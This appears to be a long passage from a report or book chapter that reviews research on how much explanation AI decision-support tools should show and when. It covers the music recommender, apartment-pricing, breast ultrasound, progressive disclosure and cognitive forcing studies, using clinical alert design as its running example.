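
In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) compare faithfulness (which they call soundness) to telling nothing but the truth, and completeness to telling the whole truth. An explanation can have one without the other. If it shows only three of the readings a system used, with their correct weights, it is faithful but incomplete, while a simplified summary of the whole system may be complete but wrong in places.

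Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, list six things a full explanation would cover: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the output, the quality of the model, and the channel that communicates all this to the user. Most research covers only the output. They also use "completeness" to mean how accurately an explanation describes the model, which is closer to faithfulness, so readers have to check what each paper means by the word.

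Studies of how much to explain often seem to contradict one another, partly because they increased different things.

### A fuller explanation that helped

Kulesza and colleagues varied the completeness and faithfulness of explanations separately. They asked 17 people without a background in computer science to listen to songs that a music recommender had picked for them. The recommender chose artists by finding listeners with similar taste, then chose songs with a set of 100 decision trees. After each song, a researcher asked the participant why they thought the system had recommended it.

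Each participant received one of four versions of the explanations on paper. The most faithful versions showed a sample of the real trees. A less faithful one showed a single tree trained to imitate all 100, and the least faithful showed a tree that used only one feature of the song, such as its loudness. The more complete versions described more of the similar listeners and showed how certain the system was, and the most complete also included a flowchart of the whole process.

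The version that was highest on both measures produced three of the four best mental models, including the highest score, 8.4 out of 10. The researchers had expected it to overwhelm people and the middle version to work best. They calculated the scores from the number of right and wrong statements each person made about the system. Most people with the middle version scored near the bottom, and so did people with the faithful but incomplete version.

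Oversimplifying caused a different problem. People who saw the one-feature trees understood the system fairly well, because they also had the flowchart, but the three lowest ratings of trust in the explanations came from this group. One of them could not understand why the explanation kept mentioning only loudness. This suspicion was justified, because the real system used several features.

With four or five people per version, these results are only suggestive. The effects of completeness and faithfulness are also hard to separate completely, because the only version with low faithfulness was highly complete. The study measured understanding rather than decisions. Participants had nothing to do but listen and study the sheets, in sessions of up to two hours, whereas a nurse may have a few seconds. Even with that much time and a full list of the system's inputs, every participant at some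 point assumed that it used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice.

### More detail, less trust

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested three amounts of explanation on 103 learners in an online course. Other learners had graded their essays, and an algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh or lenient graders. Some learners saw one sentence with their final grade, some also read how the adjustment worked, and some saw the individual grades and the adjustments as well.

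The amount of explanation reliably affected trust only among learners who got a lower grade than they had given themselves. On a scale from 0 to 6, their trust averaged 3.02 with the single sentence, 3.72 with the description of the procedure, and 2.77 with the individual grades added. An average over all learners would have hidden this effect, and Kizilcec suggests this is one reason earlier studies of transparency disagreed.

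The third version differed from the second in the kind of information it gave as well as the amount, so the result may not mean that a medium amount of explanation is best, although it is often read that way. The second version described a fair procedure, and the third also reminded disappointed learners of the grades themselves. The six groups averaged about 17 people each. The published tests compare disappointed with satisfied learners at each level of explanation, so they do not directly test the fall from 3.72 to 2.77. A clinician who disagrees with the AI is in a somewhat similar position to a disappointed learner, but she has to decide whether the AI is right, so a fall in her trust may be useful.

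In Winikoff (2026), *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shorter explanations earned more trust because they answered a narrower question. The 104 participants, recruited online, answered questions about two imaginary machines, a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. A full explanation gave all the goals, facts and preferences behind an action, while a contrastive one gave only the reasons for choosing it over a particular alternative. In an example about fetching coffee, the contrastive explanation cut six reasons to two.

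On a five-point scale, median trust was about half a point higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither differed significantly from no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the machine had done the right thing than people who read none. People did not always prefer the shorter, contrastive explanation, though. In one scenario where they didn't, it explained why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Winikoff suspects that many readers had not been wondering about tossing it, which suggests that a short explanation works only if it answers the question the user has.

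Counterfactuals can also be too simple or too elaborate. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations* (Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, 2024), 280 people recruited online rated explanations of a model that predicted credit risk. Each explanation mentioned one, two or three factors and was either a plain reason, a counterfactual, or a more complicated counterfactual with an "even if" clause. Participants rated explanations with one factor as detailed enough about 35% of the time, compared with 50% for two factors and 60% for three.

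Liedeker and colleagues conclude that medium complexity is best, but the best level depended on the type of explanation and on what participants were asked. With more factors, plain reasons became easier to understand, complicated counterfactuals became harder, and ordinary counterfactuals stayed about the same. Participants wanted more complexity when asked about detail than when asked about clarity. Nobody used the explanations to make a decision, so the study cannot show which amount is most useful.

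Sometimes a team can add information without adding much to read. A counterfactual can give a range instead of a single value, for example that the alert would disappear at any breathing rate from 12 to 20. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), counterfactuals with ranges significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation, while those with single values did not. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid important features of the case. The study does not show whether people relied on the system at the right times.

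### A clear model and an impossible apartment

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested how detail affects decisions in four experiments with 3,800 lay people. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone got the same predictions, but the display varied. The model shown used either two or eight features of the apartment, and participants saw either its prediction alone or also the weight it gave each feature.

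People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. Explanations are supposed to provide this kind of understanding, but it did not improve their own estimates. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights, although following it exactly would have been more accurate.

The study also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its predicted price was far too high. People who could see the model's weights had the cause of this error on their screens, but in the first two experiments they corrected the price less than people who could not see the weights.

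This is consistent with Kulesza and colleagues' findings, since in both studies some people who saw more detail understood the system better. But the apartment buyers also had to notice something odd about the case, which the weights did not highlight.

### Four levels for clinicians

The best evidence on how much explanation to show experts comes from the experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues with 28 clinicians. Seventeen were radiologists, five were oncologists and six had other roles in breast cancer care. They first classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant without AI. They then worked through four levels of AI support, always in the same order, with ten images at each level. The AI's accuracy was about 81%.

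The table gives the estimates for level 1 and how much each of the other levels differs from it. Ratings used five-point scales, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Level | What clinicians saw | Trust | Ease of understanding | Mental demand | Stress | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI's diagnosis | 3.03 | 3.18 | 1.71 | 1.07 | 73.6% |
| 2 | Added the probability of each diagnosis | −0.05 | −0.29 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.5 points |
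| 3 | Added the tumour's estimated location | +0.06 | −0.11 | −0.18 | +0.39* | −7.3 points* |
| 4 | Added areas of high and low confidence | −0.15 | −0.46* | −0.11 | +0.21 | −6.8 points* |

Trust did not change significantly at any level. Clinicians were more accurate with any version of the AI than without it, but less accurate at levels 3 and 4 than with the diagnosis alone. At level 4 they also took longer, agreed with the AI less and found its suggestions harder to understand. Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that the simplest version was the best of the four.

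The fixed order weakens that conclusion, because clinicians reached the later levels when they were most tired. The fall of 7 points is also less than one image in ten, so a single unusually hard image at level 3 could account for most of it. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies in their review as having a low risk of bias, and this was the only one of those with mostly negative results. That makes it worth taking seriously, but it doesn't rule out fatigue or a hard image as the explanation.

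The figures on mental effort come from Rezaeian and Bayrak's paper on confidence scores, which reports the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Its discussion describes level 4 as more mentally demanding, but none of the three estimates differs significantly from level 1, and all are slightly lower. The findings on confidence are also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. When the AI was highly confident, clinicians' trust was only 0.10 higher than at level 1, which could easily be chance, and their accuracy was 1.5 points lower.

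Each level added a new kind of information, so we can learn little from the experiment about, for instance, whether to list three readings or ten. The same difficulty affects research on operators of drones and other automated vehicles. Engineers in that field often describe transparency in levels, starting with what the system is doing, then adding its reasons, and then what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is. Rajabiyazdi's pooled analysis found no clear benefit on average, but a more transparent display helped people managing uninhabited vehicles. An operator may need a forecast of where a vehicle is heading, but a radiologist who can already see a tumour may gain little from a second way of marking it.

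### Why extra detail can hurt

**Limited attention.** A person reading an explanation is not looking at the case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in their fourth experiment by telling some participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without this message, people who saw the weights corrected the price less than those who didn't, as before. With it, the difference was no longer significant, and people corrected the price more overall. The weights also did no harm in the third experiment, where people estimated every price before they saw the model, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each apartment.

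This account also fits the finding that nurse schedulers spent a smaller share of their time looking at the shift plan when suggestions came with reasons. It may explain why a faithful but incomplete explanation did so badly in the music study. People given the real trees kept returning to those sheets, and expressed about twice as much uncertainty as the others about how the system worked.

The clinicians are a harder case because they did not report more mental effort as the explanations grew. But attention can shift to another part of the screen without the work feeling harder. A team that asks only about effort could miss the problem, so eye-tracking would be a better test.

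**Exposure of errors.** More detail gives people more chances to see that a system is unreliable. If trust falls for this reason, the fall may be a benefit. The radiologists who lost trust in the lung-nodule system had seen features that did not consistently match its verdicts. In the breast cancer experiment, clinicians rated the AI as less accurate once they could see its probabilities. But their own accuracy did not improve, as it should have if the probabilities had shown them which of the AI's diagnoses to reject.

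The apartment experiments show how easily people can miss an error that an explanation exposes. The researchers themselves used the weights to work out that the model would overprice an apartment with too many bathrooms, but they had time to study the model and were looking for faults. A hospital might therefore give the full set of weights to the people who audit a system, and give nurses a warning about unusual patients.

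An explanation can also expose an AI's errors and make people less watchful at the same time. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) asked 200 people online to classify prices with AI advice, with or without an explanation. Explanations directly reduced how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But they also made the AI seem more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people who saw it that way gave up right answers more often. The researchers assigned the explanations at random but could not assign people's trust, so the link between trusting the AI and giving up right answers is a correlation.

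Each extra reason an AI gives may conflict with the expert's own method, which gives her another chance to disagree. Suppose she would object to any given reason one time in ten, independently of the others. The chance that she objects to at least one is 27% with three reasons and 65% with ten. A radiologist might then reject a correct diagnosis because one of the reasons seemed wrong to her.

The fall in agreement at level 4 would fit this, and so would the finding that radiographers trusted the AI less when they disagreed with its heatmap. But the breast cancer experiment did not record which details clinicians objected to, so it can't show whether agreement fell because the details clashed with their own methods or because they were confused. A team can find out by asking experts to mark each item they would not have used themselves, then checking whether they reject correct advice more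 often when those items appear.

Research on teaching has found that guidance which helps novices can hinder people who already know the subject, a pattern called the expertise reversal effect. Beginners need the worked steps, but an expert has to read them, compare them with what she would have done, and work out whether any difference matters. If the same is true of AI explanations, radiologists should do best with less explanation than students need.

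In a study by Palod and colleagues, full reasoning traces seemed to help people who could not solve a problem and hinder those who said they knew the answer. Summaries made almost no difference to the second group. Palod and colleagues suggest that people who know a problem can check the AI's answer without help. But the pattern probably rests on few judgements, none of them from professionals.

Trials with professionals give the idea less support. Arrows on X-rays did not hinder radiologists, and written reasons did not make tutors less accurate. In the breast cancer experiment, experience made no significant difference to accuracy, but all the participants were professionals, and the published test did not compare how more and less experienced clinicians handled the fuller explanations. A proper test would give novices and experts the same cases with short and long explanations, and check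 whether the longer ones helped one group and hindered the other.

Limited attention has the strongest support of the four, because researchers changed what people attended to and the harm went away. But the participants were lay people, and an experienced radiologist may spot an odd case even on a crowded screen.

### Setting the default

None of these studies justifies a fixed number of reasons or words, so a team has to find the right amount for its own users. A practical way is to start with the prediction alone and keep each addition only if it helps those users.

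The team lists everything the interface might show and writes beside each item the user action that item could change. For the ward alert, showing a recent fall in blood oxygen might bring the nurse to the bedside sooner. A description of the training data would not, so it belongs in the instructions or in a report for the ward manager. Some items will have no action beside them, and the team can drop these before testing.

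For the rest, clinicians can judge old cases whose outcomes are known. They decide with the prediction alone, see one more item, and decide again. In some cases the second screen should add nothing, because people may change their minds just from being asked twice. The results might look like this invented example, with 400 decisions for each item except the warning, which applies only to a few patients:

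| Item added | Decisions that became right | Decisions that became wrong | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three main readings, with times | 30 | 8 | Keep |
| A similar past patient | 11 | 12 | Cut |
| A paragraph describing the readings | 3 | 2 | Cut |
| A warning that blood results are missing | 7 | 1 | Keep, and collect more cases |

The similar patient changed 23 decisions with no net improvement, so an item can influence decisions without being worth showing. The paragraph changed almost no decisions. The warning changed few because it seldom appeared, and the team should judge it only on the patients it concerns. A split of seven to one would arise by chance about one time in fourteen, so the result is promising but not conclusive.

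Items can also duplicate each other. If a chart and a sentence both show that a patient's breathing has quickened, removing either one may not change any decisions, but removing both might. The team should therefore cut one item at a time and test again after each cut.

When it shortens an explanation, it should leave things out openly and avoid replacing the model's reasons with simpler ones. For a feature attribution, it can calculate how much of the model's reasoning the display covers:

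coverage = total size of the contributions shown / total size of all contributions

Suppose breathing adds 8 points to a patient's score, blood oxygen adds 5, heart rate adds 3, and four other readings add 1 each, while her age subtracts 6. The contributions total 26 points, ignoring signs. Showing the three largest reasons for the alert covers 16 of those points, or 62%, but leaves out age, the only reason against it. Adding age raises coverage to 85%. A last line can give the combined 4 points from the other four readings. This shortens the nurse's list from eight lines to five and keeps it accurate.

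High coverage helps prevent the kind of oversimplification that made users lose trust in the music recommender. But it doesn't make an explanation useful, since the nurse may need information the model didn't use.

Finally, the team should test this default against a shorter and a longer version. If the team has too few experts to detect a difference, the shortest version is the sensible choice, because the nurse has to read the explanation with every alert.

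## Letting users adjust the level of detail

Even a well-tested default explanation will be too long for some users and too short for others. A nurse with six other patients may want only the main reasons for an alert, while the doctor she calls may want every reading the system used. An adjustable interface starts with the default and lets each of them choose more or less detail. This could save the nurse time without withholding anything from the doctor, but the nurse may miss the fact she most needs if it appears only in the more detailed view.

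### How the controls work

Progressive disclosure means showing a short explanation first and adding detail in steps when the user asks. Early word processors used it to hide advanced commands from beginners. On a hospital ward, the first layer of an alert might give the patient's risk score and three readings. Tapping it would open the other readings and their recent history, and a second tap would let the doctor change a reading and see the new risk score. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) describes a planned system that fetches each deeper layer only when the user opens it, so that the first text appears without delay.

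Explanation on request goes further by hiding all the reasons until the user asks for them. The nurse sees the risk and a button marked "Why?". *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends this for complex explanations, such as a card of feature attributions that pathologists can open beside a tumour image. It argues that clinicians who agree with the AI need no further explanation, while those who disagree can open one to check their own judgement.

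A detail setting applies to every alert. The nurse chooses "brief" or "full" once in her preferences, which saves tapping, but a choice she made on one busy night may last for months. With role-based defaults, the software sets the starting level based on each user's login. The nurse might see what to check at the bedside, and the doctor might see the full list of inputs.

In a conversational interface, the nurse can type a question, such as whether the patient's oxygen has been this low before, without knowing which panel holds the answer. Finally, the software can adapt the explanation automatically, either to the user, for example by showing more to someone who rarely opens any panels, or to the case, by showing more when the patient is unusual.

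### What people did with the extra detail

The case for progressive disclosure in AI draws heavily on an experiment in which people changed their minds about transparency. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) tested a program that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text, while the other also coloured each word according to how the program had interpreted it.

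After watching a demonstration in dummy Latin text, 74 online workers expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. They then used both versions to write about an emotional experience, and split evenly over which they would use again. Their trust and reported workload did not differ between the two versions, although 13 complained that the colours were distracting.

Both versions ran on the same model, but the colours let users see its odd judgements. One participant had expressed their most negative thought with the word "isolated", which the program marked as unimportant. Of those who preferred the plain gauge, 24% said it was because the gauge considered the whole context, but it didn't. Springer and Whittaker suggest that users may benefit from simplified feedback at first, even though it hides possible errors. That may be fine for a mood gauge, but a nurse who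 can't see such errors will overestimate the system.

In a second study, with 12 students, half saw the coloured words only after they had finished writing and pressed a button marked "How was this rating calculated?". One of them wanted to press it again for a fuller explanation. Springer and Whittaker took this as evidence that explanations should come in steps. They sketched a medical system that would first show a risk score with a sentence of explanation, then the most important factors, then similar patients, and finally a tool for changing the patient's data. They did not compare this design with a fixed display.

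*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) compared summary and detailed explanations of the data behind an AI system, shown to 32 participants either all at once or in steps. Detailed explanations increased perceived trust, fairness and understanding, and participants preferred them despite the greater cognitive load. Revealing the information in steps did not effectively reduce that load, though it made people feel they had learned more.

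*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), a web page about the same project, reports instead that detail revealed in steps was no more demanding than a summary and that users preferred summaries. The published abstract is more reliable, but the study had too few participants for either version to be conclusive. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) also found no significant difference in satisfaction between seeing three explanations one at a time and seeing them together, in a study of 20 people. Half of the participants were machine learning experts, and they were more critical of how complete the explanations were.

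Giving users control may also reduce the benefit of detail. In *Why should I trust you?*, Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues ran two experiments in which consumers got more or less detailed explanations of AI recommendations, either automatically or on demand. More detail made people feel they understood the system better, but the effect was weaker when they had to ask for it. The researchers attribute this to information load. A simpler possibility is that some people never asked, or read only part of what they opened.

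Designers who divide information into layers can also put the wrong information in the deepest layer. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) gave 43 people in Austria 36 printed questions and answers about a system for predicting whether job-seekers would find work. These came in three levels, with harder material in the deeper ones. They call the participants "novices" because they knew little about machine learning, but many were job counsellors or trainers and therefore experts in the domain of the decision.

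Some participants found the most critical information in the third level. The exact weight of each factor was also in a deeper level, and one group of four staff from the employment field could not work out a job-seeker's score because they had found only the rough version. In another group, three of the four members wanted to introduce the system until one of them read the weights and objected that it favoured men over women and counted caring duties only against women. All three then changed their minds. If nobody had read the weights, the group might well have approved the system.

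These counsellors are among the few professionals in this research. For the 2025 dissertation *Operationalizing Transparency in AI Systems through Progressive Disclosure in User Interface Design*, Muralidhar interviewed eight doctors and eight medical students about a layered medical prototype. Muralidhar reports favourable feedback, but not whether the prototype improved their decisions. None of the progressive disclosure studies described here shows that the technique made experts more accurate than a fixed explanation or the prediction alone did.

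### Asking questions in conversation

A conversational interface lets users choose how much explanation they see and what it covers. *TalkToModel* (2022) describes a system that answers plain-language questions about a model's predictions, and reports that it helped people, including healthcare workers, understand models much better than existing tools did. The paper leaves trials in doctors' offices and other workplaces to future research.

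*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared a chat assistant with a dashboard that explained the same heart disease model by the same methods. Five people with healthcare backgrounds used both. When they used the dashboard to find the factor that had contributed most to one patient's prediction, all five instead named the factor that mattered most across all patients. The dashboard showed both rankings side by side. With the chat assistant, four of the five named the right factor for the patient.

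The chat also confused one participant, who was asked to describe the model that had assessed the patient but described the language model running the chat instead. All three participants who gave interviews wanted a tool that combined chat and dashboard. The sample is tiny, with only five participants left after the researchers excluded another five whose submissions failed quality checks. But all five who remained used the ranking for patients in general to answer a question about one patient, and two remarked on the ambiguity, so the dashboard needs to separate the two rankings more clearly.

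The assistant also had an unusual safeguard in that its language model never received the results of the calculations it chose. The software displayed them in a fixed template, so the language model could not alter the numbers or argue persuasively for them. It could still choose the wrong calculation. The language model used in the study chose correctly for 87% of 343 test requests, but for only 2 of 15 requests that conflicted with the earlier conversation. When a request did not specify a patient, two of the other models tested sometimes picked patient 0 or 1 without flagging it. On a ward, every answer should therefore include the patient's name and the time of the data.

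The largest experiment on conversational explanation, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested 306 lay people rather than professionals. They judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the AI's prediction. Other groups could also explore explanations through a dashboard, a scripted chat, a scripted chat that referred back to the participant's own reasons, or a chat run by a language model.

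| Support | Switched to right advice after a wrong answer | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Overall accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Scripted chat using the person's reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| Language-model chat | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

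Every kind of explanation made people significantly more likely to give up a right answer, and the language model's chat did so significantly more than the dashboard. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who used the language model took nearly three times as long as those who saw only the prediction, and the two groups were almost equally accurate.

According to the paper's abstract, conversation improved understanding, but the test of that hypothesis did not support it. People who used the language model were also worse than those in the other explanation groups at identifying which factors most influenced the AI. They could ask anything, but evidently did not ask the questions that would have exposed an error.

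### Sixty alerts in a shift

The main argument for showing explanations in layers is that it saves time. Suppose a nurse receives 60 alerts in a shift, and each full explanation takes 40 seconds to read, but its first layer takes only 8. If she reads the first layer for every alert and the remaining layers for 15% of them, she spends about 13 minutes reading instead of 40.

reading time = alerts × (first layer + share opened × remaining layers)

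Reading everything takes 60 × 40 seconds, or 40 minutes. With layers, reading takes 60 × (8 + 0.15 × 32) seconds, or about 13 minutes. The nurse saves 27 minutes, which she could spend with patients.

But the 51 alerts she doesn't open may include faulty ones. Suppose 12 of the 60 alerts are based on bad data, such as a reading from a sensor that has slipped off, and she could see the problem in six of them by opening the deeper layers. If she opens nine alerts at random, she will find about one of the six. If she is good at spotting odd alerts, she might find four. If all six look plausible and she opens only alerts that surprise her, she will find none.

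A nurse shown the full explanations might not have caught all six either. Few people read 60 explanations carefully, and in the students' dropout study, online participants often spent less than five seconds on one. The fair comparison is between a layered display and the part of a long display that a tired nurse would read.

Opening explanations only on disagreement, as *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* recommends, does nothing about mistakes that the clinician and the AI share. Disagreement is also when an explanation can talk her out of a right answer. In the loan experiment, every disagreement meant that either the person or the AI was right. Compared with the prediction alone, the dashboard made people 15 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's answer when it was right and 28 points more likely when it was wrong. Taking those averages at face value, it would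 help only if the AI was right in more than about 65% of disagreements:

28 / (15 + 28) = 65%

For the language model's chat, the same calculation gives about 78%. A hospital can use past cases to estimate how often its own AI is right in such disagreements. If the figure is low, a button that shows the case for the AI's answer may do more harm than good.

Moving the relevant fact to the first layer is a better way to catch the six faulty alerts. If a line about data quality takes two seconds to read per alert, it adds two minutes to the shift, for a total of about 15. The nurse then has a chance to notice all six problems without opening anything, and the layers still save her 25 minutes.

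### What to show, and when to open a layer

**Some facts should be on the first layer at every detail setting.** These are how uncertain the prediction is, whether important data are missing or old, and whether the patient belongs to a group for which the system is known to fail. The nurse can't be expected to ask about a missing blood test if nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. The stated risk should appear on every alert, but the other two warnings should appear only when they apply, because people tend to stop reading a message that never changes.

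A team should therefore sort information by what might happen if the user missed it. Schmude and colleagues sorted theirs by difficulty, which is a poor guide to importance. For example, the weights the employment system gave to sex and caring duties are technical details, but they helped turn three people against it.

**The button's label should describe what it opens.** "Four more readings, one of which lowers the risk" gives the nurse a reason to look that "More information" doesn't. She also has to notice the button. In a study of a tutoring system described below, three of the nine students who never opened the explanations said they had not seen the button. But listing everything available can put people off. Some participants in a study by Schmude and colleagues felt overwhelmed just by knowing how much there was. Describing only the next layer is probably enough.

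**Whether a layer opens by itself should depend on the case.** Good triggers include conflicting readings, a patient unlike those in the training data, and a score that has jumped since the last check. The software can detect all of these without waiting for the nurse to become suspicious. It should also open a few alerts at random, since some errors won't set off any of these triggers. In the example, opening six flagged alerts and three random ones would take as long as opening the nine the nurse chose herself. She should still be able to open any of the others.

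Opening the deeper layers every time would defeat their purpose, and the effect would probably wear off. Eye-tracking in the tutoring study showed that nearly all the students looked at the first page of explanation for at least five seconds the first time it opened automatically. By the fourth to sixth time, they looked at it for five seconds or less.

Deeper layers of an explanation should add to the first without contradicting it. If the first layer says that four other readings contribute 4 points to the score, the next should list four readings whose contributions add up to 4. Both layers should compare the patient with the same baseline, such as her own results from yesterday. The explanation should also keep the values from the moment of the alert and mark any newer readings as new. Otherwise, a doctor who opens it 20 minutes later may find reasons that don't match the score.

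Users notice when layers of an explanation disagree. One of the staff who could not calculate the job-seeker's score asked why the general weights differed from the exact ones. In Springer and Whittaker's second study, some students thought the gauge was wrong because most of the coloured words were green. They assumed that every word counted equally, but one strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones. A sentence explaining this would have prevented the confusion.

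Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, offer a way to build consistency into the calculation. Their method explains an AI's house prices with a basic set of weights for ordinary houses, and adds adjustments for unusual ones:

contribution = (basic weight + adjustment) × value

In one of their displays, each thousand square feet adds $95,000 to the price of an ordinary house. For houses of at least 2,500 square feet, it adds another $120,000, for a total of $215,000 per thousand square feet. The software keeps as many adjustments as possible at zero so users have little new to learn. This makes the explanations slightly less faithful to the AI. Their estimates differed from the AI's price by an average of $54,000, compared with $49,000 for two independent sets of weights and $68,000 for one set covering all houses.

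The researchers taught each of 160 online workers with one of four kinds of explanation, then asked them to estimate what the AI would predict. People who learned from the incremental version took about 47 seconds, as did those who learned from a single set of weights, compared with 56 seconds for the other two groups. The incremental group also estimated the AI's prices more accurately than the single-set group. The software showed the adjustments automatically, and nobody had to decide whether a house was worth buying, so the study supports building layers this way more than it supports letting users choose them.

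### Users who never ask

The most serious objection to user control is that the people most likely to over-rely on an AI may be the least likely to open an explanation. Someone who trusts the system sees no reason to check it, so she gets less information than a sceptical colleague.

Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, studied people of roughly this kind: students who scored low on questionnaires about conscientiousness and enjoyment of mental effort. The students learned to solve logical puzzles with a tutoring system that gave hints and could explain, over several pages, why it had chosen each one. When students had to ask for these explanations, 7 of 16 opened them and only 3 went beyond the first page. When the first page opened automatically with the hint, 14 of 20 went beyond it.

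The students whose explanations opened automatically also learned much more. Between tests before and after the session, they gained on average 70% of the marks available to gain, compared with 20% for the students who had to ask for explanations. The system also showed a message asking students to reconsider if they closed the explanation quickly, but 7 of the 10 who got it dismissed it, so the automatic opening probably accounts for most of the difference between the groups.

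This is good evidence that people who would benefit from explanations can miss them when they are behind a button, but weaker evidence for adapting explanations to personality. Every student in the experiment had the same low scores, so it can't show whether others would have been better off with the button. An earlier study with the same system, which Bahel and colleagues summarise, suggests they might, since highly conscientious students learned more from hints without explanations. Applying this in a hospital would still be difficult, because nurses may reasonably object to having personality tests determine what their screens show, and learning from a tutor is not much like deciding whether to believe an alert.

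The same pattern may hold among clinicians. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of nephrology and obstetrics, junior clinicians explored an interactive system less than senior ones did. Three juniors were right 60% of the time with the system and 73% without it, while five seniors were right 80% with it and 56% without. Neither difference was significant, and with so few people, both could easily be due to chance.

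The loan experiment suggests that more explanation would not protect people who over-rely, which weakens this objection. People using the scripted chats had to look at at least two kinds of explanation before they could finish, and they still gave up right answers more often than people who saw none. A trusting nurse needs a sign that something is wrong with this alert, and having to read three more screens of reasons may simply make her more trusting.

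Warnings about uncertainty, missing data and known failures should therefore appear whether or not a nurse asks for them, and the triggers for opening a layer should depend mainly on the patient. Both then work the same way however many layers a nurse opens. The hospital can adapt to individuals more cautiously, for instance by offering practice on old cases to anyone who regularly accepts alerts despite a visible fault. It can also ask staff for their own judgement before they see the advice, which changes when they see it but not how much detail they get.

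A team can test whether this is enough by first recording how often each nurse opens the deeper layers, then randomly assigning nurses to the layered display, a fixed full display, or the first layer alone. Among the nurses who rarely opened the deeper layers in the first period, the team should compare how many faulty alerts they catch with each display. If these nurses do worse with the layered display than with the full one, the first layer is missing something they need. Comparing nurses who open explanations with those who don't would be misleading, because the two groups differ in other ways too.

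## Choosing when the explanation appears

A team can change how people use an AI's advice just by showing it earlier or later. Suppose a dermatologist examines a mark on a patient's back. She suspects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer that rarely spreads, but the AI classifies it as melanoma, which is far more dangerous. The software could present its material in at least four sequences.

| Sequence | What the dermatologist sees |
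|---|---|
| Everything at once | "Melanoma, 70%" and the reasons for it, next to the photograph |
| Own judgement first | A box for her diagnosis, then the AI's output and reasons, then a chance to change her answer |
| Evidence without a recommendation | Features for and against any diagnosis she selects, but not which one the AI rates highest |
| Explanation only when needed | Reasons only if the AI is unsure or her diagnosis differs from its output |

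People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay too close to it, a bias called anchoring. A dermatologist who first sees "melanoma" on the screen may look for signs of melanoma and stop when she finds some. Judging first removes that anchor, but her own answer can become another one. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with people who were not experts. Participants with less time were less likely to move far enough from a wrong AI prediction when they saw it first, and less likely to accept the AI's prediction when it came after their own answer.

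### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means adding steps that interrupt a quick decision and make people think before they accept advice. Doctors used it before AI, for example in checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 online workers, who had to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals.

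Some participants saw the AI's suggestions and explanations immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them. The table combines these three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from one another.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
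| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The 19-point gain on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points, but overall accuracy rose by only 1. This implies that people in the forcing groups did slightly worse when the AI was right, probably because they rejected more good advice.

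Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also trusted these designs a little less and were less keen to use them again, but neither difference was significant. The evidence that people dislike the designs that help them comes mainly from correlations showing that, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

People who enjoy effortful thinking seemed to gain most from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of fully correct answers, with both the right ingredient and the right substitute, from 2% to 11%, compared with a rise from 3% to 6% for everyone else. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, respectively), so the difference in benefit is less certain than the paper suggests. People who enjoy effortful thinking also trusted and liked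 the forcing designs less.

### When judging first did not help

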